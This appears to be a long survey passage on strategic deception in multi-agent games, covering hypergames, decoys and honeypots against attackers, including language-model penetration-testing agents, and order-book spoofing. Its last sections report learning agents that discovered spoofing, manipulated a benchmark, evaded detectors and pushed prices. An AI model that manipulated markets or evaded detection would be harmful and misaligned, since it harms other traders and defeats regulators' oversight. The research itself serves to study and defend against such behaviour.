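Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by the evidence still gives zero. A pursuer that has given a third harbour zero probability will never come to see it as the target, even if the evader lands there. Huang and Zhu avoid this problem by assuming that every player knows all the possible types and gives each a probability above zero. They also assume that the players know how the noise behaves, since the pursuer needs this to judge how strongly a move supports each target.

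*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) examines agents that choose among a list of possible behaviours for the other agents. It extends an earlier proof that beliefs about these behaviours can converge. Earlier work had linked the initial probabilities given to the behaviours to the equilibrium that learning agents reach, and the paper finds that agents can compute these probabilities automatically, with consistent effects on performance. If the true behaviour is not on the list, an agent may still complete its task well, provided that the listed behaviours match the true one closely enough in a sense that engineers can check. A victim of deception therefore does not always need to have its opponent's exact behaviour on the list, though an imprecise list is riskier when the opponent is looking for gaps in it.

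The victim may also know every type but misjudge how a deceiver behaves. Observers in this field often assume that a robot takes roughly the most efficient path to its goal, as in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025). In a simple version of this rule, the observer divides a goal's likelihood by e, about 2.7, for each unit of length the path so far has added to the trip there. If two goals start out equally likely and the path adds two units to the trip to one but none to the other, the second goal's probability rises to 88%. A deceiver that knows the rule can calculate how much each detour will shift the observer's belief.

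Rostobaya and colleagues gave their defender this rule, and its average result fell slightly, from 11.4 to 11.0. It did much better against attackers bound for goal 2, placing 15 units at their goal instead of 6, but much worse against those bound for goal 1, placing 8.3 instead of 15. However, the attackers were still using routes designed for the equilibrium defender. An attacker that knew about the mistake could do at least as well, and perhaps much better.

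*Multi-agent Deception in Attack-Defense Stochastic Game* (Li, 2020) describes several defenders who deceive an attacker by fully exploiting its mistaken assumption about how they move. They protect a grid with two possible targets, only one of which is valuable. The attacker at first considers each equally likely to be the valuable one. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule, but assumes that the defenders are not trying to hide anything. If defenders with nothing to hide would usually stay near the valuable target, the attacker treats every step towards a target as evidence that the target is valuable.

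The defenders can calculate the attacker's belief exactly, because they see everything it sees and know the rule it uses to update that belief. They simulate two steps ahead, including how each move will change the belief, and choose the best plan. This earned them an average of about 3.3, in a game where the valuable target and a capture are each worth 5. A standard Bayesian equilibrium strategy that looked one step ahead earned −0.6. Some of this difference may come from the extra step of planning rather than deception.

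The defenders did even better when there were more possible targets. Li also tested versions of the defenders' method that saved computation by simulating only some of the possible moves. These versions earned about 1.2 against the attacker they were designed for, but −0.9 against one that chose its moves differently. Versions that simulated every move did almost as well against the second attacker as against the first.

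### Deception that agents learn by practice

The agents in these models start with a rule for deceiving or for updating beliefs. Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, instead train two neural networks by trial and error, one for a robber and one for the police. The robber crosses a grid, usually 7 × 7, to one of several exits, known only to the robber. After each of the robber's moves, the police send one unit to an exit. The police network receives the robber's position, the exits and its own past choices, but does not calculate explicit probabilities.

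The training guides the networks towards some of their behaviour. It rewards the police for sending units to the exit that the robber has just approached, and penalises the robber for taking time and for police at its true exit. In the two-exit game, the police wasted 46.6% of their units on false exits without this guidance and 28.6% with it.

The study measures deception by the share of police units sent to false exits. Its results against the trained police are as follows.

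| Setting | Robber takes shortest path | Robber visits one false exit first | Trained robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 28.6% | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| Two exits, obstacles | 32.0% | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| Four exits | 57.1% | 66.0% | 44.4% |
| Four exits, obstacles | 57.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| Changing exits | 53.1% | 64.0% | 40.3% |
| Changing exits, obstacles | 52.8% | 60.2% | 72.3% |

In four of the six settings, the trained robber misled the police no more than a robber that went straight to its exit. One likely reason is that the robber and police networks trained together, so the police had the most practice against this opponent. The trained robber did best in complicated settings with obstacles, but Mareddy and Maity report that the simpler robbers often crashed into them, which cut their trips short and makes the comparison less fair.

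The percentages also don't account for how long the robber takes. A robber that reaches its exit in seven moves while the police waste 28.6% of their units meets five units there. One that takes 14 moves while the police waste 34% meets about nine, so it is less likely to escape even though it is more deceptive by this measure.

The paper describes the trained police as consistently better than police following an earlier game-theoretic strategy, but its table shows that the game-theoretic police wasted fewer units against every type of robber in the two-exit game. In the last setting, police who chose exits at random wasted 70.3% against the trained robber, and the trained police did slightly worse. The study therefore shows that networks can learn to play this kind of game, but it is weak evidence that they learn to deceive well.

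### Why concealment fades, and what prolongs it

A robot with a destination eventually has to go there, and every step gives its opponent more evidence of its goal. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in movement between robots with different goals is large compared with the noise.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the expected moves of two types differ by d. Each observation then typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true type by

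e^(d²/2σ²)

Forty observations multiply the odds by nearly 500 million if d equals σ, but by only 1.2 if d is a tenth of σ, which moves a 50% belief to about 55%. This is why the evader in the drone chase could not distinguish pursuers of nearly equal manoeuvrability.

A robot can also keep d small on purpose by moving as another type would. Milzman and Maity calculate how long this is worth doing. Their pursuer and evader move without noise, so any difference in how the two types move would reveal the evader's type. They prove that any equilibrium of their game has two phases. Both types of evader move identically in the first phase, then each plays as if its type were public in the second, and the evader's main decision is when to switch.

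In one pursuit example, the evader moves 1.5 times as effectively along one axis as along the other, and the pursuer doesn't know which axis that is. The chase lasts 10 units of time. Around time 5, the pursuer's effectiveness falls from about 1.0 to 0.2, while the evader's rises from about 0.15 to 0.8. Once the pursuer is weak, it can make little use of learning which type the evader is, so the best time for the evader to reveal its type is partway through the chase. The more suddenly the advantage shifts, the closer the best time gets to 5 and the more the evader gains from waiting.

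This calculation assumes that the evader chooses its plan before it learns its own type. Once it knows its type, an evader of one type might do better by revealing itself early, which would also expose the other type. Milzman and Maity leave open whether both types would keep to the plan.

The map can also make concealment last longer. Rostobaya and colleagues generated 200 random 20 × 20 grids at each of several obstacle densities. On average, attackers gained less from deception as obstacles became more common, but the results also varied more. Obstacles prolonged the defender's uncertainty when they kept the routes to both goals together and ended it when they forced the routes apart early. From some starting points, the attacker's best plan was to go straight to its goal.

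A robot can hide a capability for longer than a destination if it doesn't need to use the capability. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) studies a version of a classic game in which a fast car that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile target. The target can move at two speeds, and the car assumes that the highest speed it has seen so far is the target's limit. The target can therefore hide its higher speed until it first uses it. The study finds that this deception helps the target from some starting positions but not from others.

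## Decoys and players who misread the game

The car that treats its target's highest observed speed as the target's limit is playing a game in which a faster target does not exist, rather than weighing up two possible types of target. A hypergame, an idea Bennett introduced in 1977, models this kind of mistake by giving each player its own version of the game. That version may leave out an action or a player, or contain the wrong preferences for someone.

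*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how a player can misread a game. One player doesn't realise that scissors is allowed, so it should always choose paper, which can't lose in the game that player thinks it is playing. The other player can then win every time by choosing scissors.

Theorists sort hypergames by level. At level 0, all players have the same version of the game. At level 1, the versions differ but no player knows it. At level 2, at least one player knows that another's version is wrong. Planned deception needs level 2, because the deceiver solves the victim's version to predict what the victim will do, then chooses its own best response in the true game.

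In the signalling models, all players agree on the list of possible types, so the victim can allow for bluffing. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an attacker that jams a vehicle's sensors without knowing that the vehicle has an extra one. The attacker has no list of sensors that might be hidden, so it cannot assign them probabilities.

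*Hypergames and Bayesian games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) shows that hypergames can be rewritten as games with types. But the rewritten game must list possibilities the victim has never thought of, which makes it an awkward description of how the victim reasons.

### A bluff that changes the victim's beliefs

*Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2011) considers a deceiver that knows the victim's preferences and what the victim believes about the deceiver's preferences. The players take turns changing their actions. The victim sees each of the deceiver's moves, assumes the deceiver moved because it prefers the new outcome, and revises its beliefs to fit.

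Suppose two fleets of robot taxis serve the same city. One fleet, the victim, can stay in the suburbs or move into the airport market. The other, the deceiver, already serves the airport and can charge full or low fares there. The table ranks the four outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Victim's location | Deceiver's fares | Victim's ranking | Deceiver's true ranking | Victim's first belief about the deceiver's ranking | Victim's belief after the bluff |
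|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | Full | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Airport | Full | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Suburbs | Low | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Airport | Low | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Before it moves, the victim checks whether the deceiver has a reply that the deceiver would like and that would leave the victim worse off than before. If so, the victim stays where it is. Play starts with the victim in the suburbs and the deceiver charging low fares.

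1. The deceiver raises its fares. The victim expects this, since it believes the deceiver prefers full fares even if it then has to share the airport.
2. The victim enters the airport market. It believes the deceiver would lose by cutting fares in reply, so it feels safe.
3. The deceiver cuts its fares anyway, which gives both fleets their worst outcome. The victim concludes that the deceiver prefers a fare war to sharing the airport, and swaps those two outcomes in its belief.
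4. The victim goes back to the suburbs.
5. The deceiver restores full fares. The victim would still like to return to the airport, but now expects another fare war, so it stays away.

If the deceiver had played honestly, it would have stopped after the second step and shared the airport. Accepting its worst outcome for a short time lets it end up with its best outcome instead.

The victim started with a correct belief and replaced it with a false one because of what it observed. Gharesifard and Cortés note that this swapping rule brings beliefs closer to the truth if both players are rational, meaning that each move improves the position of the player who makes it. The deceiver's fare cut breaks that assumption. A victim that allowed for bluffing would not have revised its belief so readily.

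Gharesifard and Cortés call a sequence of moves stealthy if every move before the last fits what the victim already believes. The last move surprises the victim, who treats it as new information about the deceiver's preferences instead of a sign of deception.

They prove that a stealthy deception is possible when two conditions hold. The deceiver must have a reply that would make the victim regret the move the deceiver wants to prevent. It must also be able to reach a position where it can demonstrate that reply, using only moves the victim would expect.

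In their example, the victim has five actions and the deceiver ten, which gives 50 outcomes. The deceiver needs four unsurprising moves to get into position, two of them by the victim. It knows which moves would look like improvements to the victim but not which one the victim will pick, so it assigns higher probabilities to the outcomes the victim likes more. It estimates that the route will work with probability 0.52. If the victim takes a different turn, the deceiver calculates a new route. Their algorithm always finds a stealthy route if one exists. The journal extension, *Stealthy Deception in Hypergames Under Informational Asymmetry* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2014), uses the same framework to define several kinds of belief manipulation.

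*Deceptive Labeling* (2020) makes a stricter assumption than earlier models, that a victim notices the gap in its information as soon as the deceiver departs from what looks like a rational strategy. A stealthy deceiver must therefore avoid any such move until it is certain to succeed whatever the victim does.

### An attacker with a false map

*Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs with Deception* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies this stricter standard to defending a computer network, where the defender deceives the attacker. It represents the conflict as a graph of positions joined by possible moves. At each position, either the attacker or the defender moves, and the attacker wins if it reaches a real target.

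The defender can turn some positions into decoys, which hold the attacker once it enters. Some are traps, which look like ordinary steps toward a target. For example, the defender might fix a software flaw but leave it looking open. Others are fake targets, such as an imitation data server, which look worth reaching. The attacker's false map therefore has the right connections but shows traps as ordinary positions and fake targets as real ones.

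If the attacker always takes a shortest route, the defender can compute its strategy in three steps.

1. It works out how far each position is from the nearest apparent target on the attacker's false map. Where the attacker moves, this is one more than the distance from the best position it can move to. Where the defender moves, it is one more than the distance from the worst position for the attacker.
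2. It crosses out every attacker move that does not shorten this distance.
3. It works backwards from the decoys on the graph that is left. It marks a defender position if at least one move leads to a decoy or a marked position, and an attacker position if every remaining move does.

The defender can lead the attacker into a decoy from any marked position. Keeping the deception secret doesn't limit the defender's moves along the way, because the attacker believes it can win whatever the defender does and so finds none of those moves strange.

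The paper's worked example has 12 positions, numbered s0 to s11, with real targets at s0 and s1. Without decoys, the attacker can force its way to a real target from every position except s10 and s11. The defender then puts a fake target at s7. The distances below count both players' moves.

| Attacker's position | Distance to a real target without decoys | Distance to the nearest apparent target | What the attacker does |
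|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | 1 | 1 | Enters the real target s0 |
| s5 | 2 | 1 | Enters the fake target s7 |
| s8 | 4 | 1 | Enters the fake target s7 |

At s9, the defender can send the attacker to s6 or s8. It chooses s8 because it couldn't keep the attacker away from the real targets if the attacker reached s6.

A trap at s7 would not save s5, because the attacker would see s7 as an ordinary position three moves from a target and go to s2 instead, then to s0. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that, against an attacker that takes shortest routes, fake targets protect at least as many positions as traps in the same places.

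The defence of s8 doesn't depend on deception. Every path from s8 to a real target passes through s7, so the decoy would stop even an attacker that knew about it. At s5, however, an attacker that recognised the decoy could go to s2 instead.

### Sure and almost-sure deception

Kulkarni and colleagues define two standards of success. In deceptive sure winning, the attacker always takes a shortest route and must be certain to enter a decoy within a limited number of moves. In deceptive almost-sure winning, the attacker chooses at random among all moves after which it believes it can still win, and it must enter a decoy with probability one, with no limit on the number of moves.

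Suppose the attacker can step straight into a fake target or take a longer route to a real one. An attacker that takes the shortest route always enters the fake target. One that chooses randomly sometimes takes the longer route and wins, so the defender can't guarantee success. The defender never protects more positions against a randomising attacker than against a shortest-route attacker, and sometimes protects fewer.

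Fake targets also lose their advantage over traps when the attacker randomises. Making a position look like a target shortens some routes on the attacker's map, but this attacker ignores route length, so both kinds of decoy protect exactly the same positions.

### Where to put the decoys

Kulkarni and colleagues test decoy placement in a game between a cat and a mouse on a 7 × 7 grid. The mouse wants either of two pieces of cheese, and the cat can catch the mouse or lure it into a decoy. The game has 4,050 positions, each defined by the animals' locations and whose turn it is. In some of these, the mouse could force a win if there were no decoys. The value of deception is the share of those positions that the decoys turn into wins for the cat.

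A single trap works best next to one piece of cheese, where it has a value of 0.28. Adding a second trap near the other piece raises the value to 0.5. A single fake cheese works best at the centre of the grid, where it draws the mouse away from both real pieces.

The algorithm finds the best position for the first decoy, keeps it there, and then finds the best position for the second. This took 85 calculations (43 + 42), whereas checking every pair of positions would have taken 903. Under certain mathematical conditions, the method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value.

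The algorithm can still miss the best combination of decoys. In one randomly generated game with 150 positions, its first fake target had a value of 0.75, while a trap at the same position would have had a value of 0.42. Adding a second fake target raised the value to 0.79, but a different pair would have reached 0.81. Kulkarni and colleagues chose this game and three others because they were interesting, so the results don't show how well decoys work in a typical network.

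### How exactly the deceiver must know the mistake

These models can be criticized for assuming that the deceiver knows exactly how the victim is mistaken. The taxi fleet has to know what its rival believes about it, and the network defender has to know that the attacker suspects nothing. If either is wrong, its calculation may fail.

The objection is weaker for decoys than for preferences. A network defender knows where the decoys are because it put them there. It also doesn't need to predict the attacker's exact route, because its strategy works against every shortest route on the false map. If the attacker randomises, the defender only has to assume that each sensible move has some chance of being chosen. But the defender still has to know the real network and the attacker's goal, and it has to be right that the attacker trusts the false map.

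*Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li et al., 2020) adds a mechanism that warns the deceiver when its model of the adversary may contain errors. In this paper, the adversary doesn't know the deceiver's task but knows that its own information is incomplete.

In the hidden-sensor game studied by Udupa and colleagues, the defender reveals the sensor by using it, but the attacker then needs time to start jamming it. The defender first works out which positions would let it complete its mission after revealing the sensor, given that delay. It then plans how to reach one of them while the attacker still believes the game has no hidden sensor.

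If the defender made an irrational-looking move without using the sensor, the attacker would realise that its model was wrong but not know how. Udupa and colleagues prove that such a move never helps a defender that wants to succeed with probability one. In their model, the defender still has to know how long the attacker takes to react.

Another approach lets both sides be unsure. Wan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a surveillance fleet protected by honey drones, which broadcast stronger signals than the working drones to draw attacks away from them. The attacker tries to overload drones with traffic and chooses its targets by signal strength. Each side updates its view of the other during the mission and values an option as

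(1 − g) × value if its beliefs are right + g × value in the worst case

where g, between 0 and 1, measures how unsure it is. If an attack is worth 10 by the attacker's beliefs and 2 in the worst case, an attacker with g = 0.25 values it at 8. The attacker's g falls as its attacks succeed, and falls faster if it is good at detecting deception.

The defender uses these values to guide a neural network early in its training. The fleet performed its mission up to twice as well as it did with defences that lacked honey drones. The simulation shows that decoys can help without an exact model of the attacker, though the simulated attackers had only a limited ability to detect the decoys.

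### Attackers that suspect decoys

Suspicion can slow human attackers down. *Rouxii* (2026) describes the Tularosa study of 130 professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to test their security. Those who had merely heard that deception might be present made less progress and used more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. Attackers who suspect deception have to spend effort deciding which information to trust. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) proposes that attackers engage with a target only when their belief that it is genuine exceeds their scepticism.

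AI attackers can benefit from suspecting that a target is a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI system correctly identified open-source honeypots, which are decoy computer systems, in 97% of cases when instructed to look for specific clues, compared with 19% without those instructions.

Recognizing a decoy matters most when it changes how an attacker uses its resources. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model agent on a pool of 20 machines, eight of them decoys. The agent spotted half the decoys before entering them and rejected no real machines. Checking again after entry cut the average cost of a decoy it had entered by 91.6%.

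With a budget of $5 for running the model, the suspicious agent broke into an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 3.00 for an agent that divided its budget equally among the machines and 2.33 for one that chose machines at random. With only $1, all three averaged 0.33, because the cost of breaking into any machine mattered more than the choice of target. Xie and colleagues ran each case only three times. They also set up the decoys to differ from the real machines in the way the second check tested, so decoys in actual use may be harder to detect.

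An attacker may also avoid a decoy without suspecting it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) placed decoys beside a real weakness, a page that leaked a working access key. In two runs, an AI agent went straight to the leaked key, copied the protected records and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the system in 60 sessions with a small model, which had instructions on where to look.

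| Version | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the system caught and blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak provided all of the protection, and the fake key added detection. The fake key caught the agent because it lay where the agent was already going, like the decoy on the only route from s8. The models were small and ran in one artificial system, and a more capable attacker might check a key before using it.

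Ghifiardi also found that decoys can mislead legitimate users, a problem the graph models leave out because they contain no such users. In another trial, an AI agent with permission to use the system already had the correct key but used the fake one, and the system blocked it.

Defenders are also making decoys that adapt to the attacker. *Say Shibboleth* describes one system that adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the attacking agent has done so far. This could make decoys harder to recognise from a fixed list of clues, but its effect on an attacker that expects such changes is not yet known.

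### The same method in attack

Trencsenyi and colleagues identified 49 studies that use hypergames in ways suited to autonomous agents, with cybersecurity the most active field. Much of that work concerns defence, but the same mathematics also covers an attacker that gives its victim a false picture, predicts what the victim will do, and acts consistently with what the victim expects.

Suppose a controller keeps a chemical tank at 60 degrees, and an attacker alters the sensor so that it reads five degrees too low. The controller then heats the tank to 65 degrees, where the sensor reads 60. If the attacker changes the reading gradually, the controller detects only small errors like those it normally corrects.

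Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020) use hypergames in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* to analyse attacks that steer an automatic controller by falsifying sensor readings or altering settings. Their motivation was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that physically damaged an industrial control system.

A controller can limit the damage from deception without first detecting it. *Metagames and Hypergames for Deception-Robust Control* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) develops control strategies that limit what an attacker can gain, even if the attacker can choose between different kinds of attack. The paper demonstrates the approach in simulations of a realistic building control system.

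## False orders in a market of trading algorithms

In a financial market, an order to buy or sell can serve as a decoy. Most exchanges keep a limit order book, which lists the orders waiting to trade. A limit order gives a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. If it matches an order already in the book, the two trade immediately at the waiting order's price. Otherwise it waits until another order matches it or its owner cancels it.

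Suppose buyers are waiting for two units at 100 and four at 99, while sellers offer three at 102 and five at 103. The best bid is 100 and the best ask is 102. A trader then adds an order to buy 200 units at 99. Demand now looks far greater than supply, so traders who read the order book may expect the price to rise. The new order probably won't trade, because anyone who wants to sell gets a better price from the buyers at 100. If the price rises, the trader who placed the order can sell at the higher price and then cancel the order.

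The US Dodd-Frank Act, which outlawed spoofing in 2010, defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020). *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example from a 2013 notice by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that lasted 0.6 seconds. The trader allegedly placed large sell orders to push the price down, bought at the lower price, then replaced the sell orders with large buy orders and sold at a higher price.

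In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Before the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US stock indexes plunged and quickly recovered, Sarao allegedly used a program to place about $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a fall. The program replaced or modified the orders 19,000 times before cancelling them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, concluded that this caused a significant imbalance in orders, though later research casts doubt on whether it caused the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

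### Traders who read the order book

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates a market in which 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one security over 10,000 time steps. The 2021 article of the same title extends this model. Random shocks move the security's true value away from 100,000, and it then drifts back. Each trader returns about every 200 steps, receives a noisy estimate of the true value, and replaces its old order with a new one for a single unit. The traders differ in how much they want to hold the security, so both sides can gain from a trade.

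Some traders follow a "zero intelligence" strategy and ignore all waiting orders except those at the best prices. They estimate what a unit is worth to them and ask for a random profit on top. False orders deep in the book don't affect their estimates.

Other traders use heuristic belief learning, which estimates from recent orders how likely each price is to succeed. For a buyer considering a bid at price P, the estimate is

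chance of trading = A / (A + R)

where A counts past bids at P or lower that traded, plus sell orders at P or lower, and R counts bids at P or higher that failed. A bid that has waited for less than 200 steps counts as a partial failure. The buyer chooses the price that maximises this chance times its profit from the trade.

Suppose a unit is worth 105 to a buyer choosing between bids of 99 and 101. At 99, A is 8 and R is 4, so the chance of a trade is 8/12, or 67%, and the expected gain is 4. At 101, A is 9 and R is 1, so the expected gain is 3.6 and the buyer prefers 99. A spoofer's orders at 99 then add 20 to R. The chance of a trade at 99 falls to 8/32, or 25%, and the expected gain falls to 1.5. The expected gain at 101 is still 3.6, so the buyer now bids 101. Sellers who read the book take the same false bids as a sign that they can ask for more.

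The spoofer arrives at step 1,000 and keeps an order for 200 units just below the best bid. Genuine orders on each side of the book average only 12 units with 28 traders and 30 units with 65. Whenever the best bid changes, the spoofer cancels its order and places a new one. It can react instantly in this model, so its false orders never trade, whereas a real spoofer runs some risk that they will. The spoofer needs enough traders to read the book, but unlike the firm that copied its rival's price experiments, it doesn't need to know how any particular trader is learning at that moment.

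### Prices and profits with and without spoofing

For each market, Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 pairs of simulations that differed only in whether the spoofer was present. Spoofing raised prices in every market where some traders read the order book, by at most a few tens of units on a price of about 100,000. The rise was larger with 28 traders than with 65. The effect tended to grow where most traders read the book, because they took each other's higher bids as confirmation, and faded where most ignored the book. It also weakened towards the end as traders' own estimates of the final value improved.

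Spoofing also made prices less accurate. Wang and Wellman found that it significantly widened the typical gap between the trading price and an estimate of the true value.

The experiment also tested whether spoofing pays. The spoofer buys one unit below 100,000, spoofs for 1,000 steps, and sells above 100,000. This plan makes money even without spoofing, because prices tend to return to 100,000. The table shows averages across markets, and each net change is the sum of the two rows above it.

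| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in book readers' total gains | −184 | −238 |
| Change in other traders' total gains | +19 | +40 |
| Net change | −165 | −198 |
| Spoofer's profit if it only buys, waits and sells | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Spoofer's profit if it also spoofs | 206.1 | 50.5 |

Spoofing adds only about 4 to the spoofer's profit and costs the other traders roughly 40 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the spoofing lasted nine times as long in the simulations that measured the traders' losses. The spoofer made no trades in those simulations, so nobody gained what the other traders lost overall. Their net loss was less than 1% of the greatest possible gains from trade, and it came from worthwhile trades that didn't happen or that happened between the wrong traders.

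Other simulations also suggest that spoofing works best when few genuine orders are waiting. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found spoofing much less profitable, and less harmful to other traders, in highly liquid markets, where traders can easily find someone to trade with. In *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020), the spoofer profits when its false orders outnumber the genuine ones. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulates 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders that predict prices from the order book. Larger false orders harm the fast traders more, up to a limit.

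### When traders can change strategy

Traders who lose money by reading the order book may stop reading it. To find the long-run effect, Wang and Wellman let traders choose among 11 strategies, of which seven ignore the book and four learn from it. They simulated many combinations to estimate what each strategy earns, then looked for a mix of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium.

The search starts with every trader using the same strategy. If one trader could do better by switching to a different strategy, the researchers add that strategy and solve the larger game. They repeat this until no strategy on the list offers an improvement.

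There are more than 470 million ways to divide 28 traders among 11 strategies, so the researchers approximate the market with a four-player game, which has only 1,001 possible combinations of strategies. To estimate one trader's payoff, they split the other 27 into three groups of nine and have everyone in a group use the same strategy.

They solved each market once without the spoofer and once with it. The table shows six of the 18 markets and gives two figures where the search found two equilibria. "Noise" is the error in traders' own estimates.

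| Market | Book readers, no spoofing | Book readers, spoofing | Total gains, no spoofing | Total gains, spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders, small shocks, medium noise | 100% | 91% | 18,189 | 18,040 |
| 28 traders, medium shocks, low noise | 58% or 0% | 0% | 17,947 or 16,693 | 16,774 |
| 28 traders, large shocks, high noise | 87% | 97% | 18,253 | 17,999 |
| 65 traders, small shocks, high noise | 94% | 80% or 74% | 42,946 | 43,061 or 43,103 |
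| 65 traders, medium shocks, high noise | 86% | 75% or 76% | 43,265 | 43,038 or 43,101 |
| 65 traders, large shocks, medium noise | 37% or 32% | 0% | 42,383 or 42,144 | 40,091 |

Spoofing usually reduces the share of traders that learn from the order book, but some remain in most markets, so spoofing continues to work. Reading the book remains worthwhile because it reveals what other traders know. In the 28-trader market with small shocks and low noise, total gains are 18,076 with spoofing and 16,929 if no trader may learn from the book.

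The heaviest losses occur when traders stop reading the order book altogether. In the last market in the table, the false orders no longer mislead anyone, but total gains still fall by about 5% because the traders have stopped learning from each other. The search doesn't find every equilibrium, so there may be another in which some traders still read the book.

### Hiding part of the order book

Regulators struggle to identify spoofing because cancelling an order is normal. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq and half of all orders lasted less than a second. A fee for cancelling would also penalise honest traders. Fines can deter spoofing if the authorities can catch the spoofer. In a model by Cartea (2020), an investor spoofs less as the expected fine rises.

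Wang and colleagues therefore tested a defence they call cloaking, which doesn't require detection. The exchange hides a fixed number of price levels on each side of the book, starting with the best. If it hid one level in the opening example, traders would no longer see the orders at 100 and 102. The spoofer would have to place its order below 99, where the order would have less influence.

The test used 64 traders and an exploiter that could choose whether to spoof. The table gives the traders' total gains, excluding the exploiter's profit. The figures are midpoints of the published confidence intervals. Where the table gives a range, it covers several equilibria.

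| Size of shocks | Levels hidden | Gains if nobody may spoof | Gains if the exploiter may spoof | Chance that it spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 42,225 | 41,793 | 100% |
| Small | 1 | 41,873–41,948 | 41,948 | 0% |
| Medium | 0 | 42,089 | 41,753–41,777 | 100% |
| Medium | 1 | 41,934–42,033 | 41,890–42,033 | 0% or 71% |
| Large | 0 | 41,700–41,869 | 41,710 | 100% |
| Large | 1 | 41,593 | 41,192–41,593 | 0% or 100% |

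With small shocks, hiding one level lowers the traders' gains by 0.7–0.8% if nobody would have spoofed, and raises them by about 0.4% if the exploiter would have. Most of that increase is money the exploiter would otherwise have taken, since total gains including its profit barely change. The differences are close to the margin of error.

Cloaking does more harm when shocks are large, because hidden orders may be out of date by the time traders see them. Hiding four levels in that market drives out all the book readers and reduces gains by about 5%, even without a spoofer.

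A spoofer can try to get around cloaking with small test orders that find the hidden bids. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk outweigh the gains, since test orders sometimes trade by accident. However, some versions of this strategy earned more than the exploiter's equilibrium profit. Most of these needed several attempts per time step, which might not be a problem for a fast trading program.

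### More cautious learning

Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring the part of the order book where false orders are likely. The spoofer places its order just behind the best bid, so a trader can leave out the second price level when it estimates its chances of trading. Without spoofing, traders who read the order book earned about 650 each, and ignoring the second level made no measurable difference. Ignoring the best bid and ask instead lowered their earnings by 8 to 10 each.

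In the small-shock market, spoofing reduced total gains from 42,096 to 41,687 when every trader read the whole order book and remembered five trades. When every trader ignored the second level of the book, total gains were 42,116 even with the spoofer present.

The spoofer could respond by moving its order behind the second-best bid, but the order would then have less effect. Even against traders who read the whole book, this move cut spoofing's extra profit from 42 to 11 with small shocks and from 61 to 17 with medium ones. A spoofer that spread false orders over several levels might be harder to ignore, but the experiments don't test this.

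Wang and colleagues also tried letting traders adjust their chosen price by a small random amount to make a quick trade more likely. This raised gains with or without spoofing, but didn't stop false orders from misleading traders. Combining the two changes worked best. With medium shocks, total gains ranged from 41,838 to 42,305 without spoofing and from 41,898 to 42,321 with it. The combined protection didn't clearly reduce gains when nobody spoofed.

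### Agents that discover manipulation

The researchers programmed the spoofer in these experiments, but learning agents can also discover manipulation on their own. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trader that learned by trial and error to maximise profit, and began spoofing once it could place and cancel limit orders. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes another that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. It also reports that a spoofer can adapt to evade better and better detectors, but that its spoofing becomes less effective as it does so.

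An agent can manipulate prices without false orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market in which an order 20 times as large as another has only 35% more lasting effect on the price. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything at once before the price falls much.

After 500 practice rounds, the agent had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell on the last. It made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were fairly calm. A rival method that was given the correct form of the market model, but had to estimate its parameters from 500 trades, lost money.

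Two details weaken this result. No method made a significant profit when volatility was set to the level Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated from Microsoft's shares, more than five times the level in the successful tests. The training reward also increased, up to a point, with the amount the agent bought at each step. When the researchers reversed that part of the reward, the agent sold first instead, so the reward may have guided it towards the pattern.

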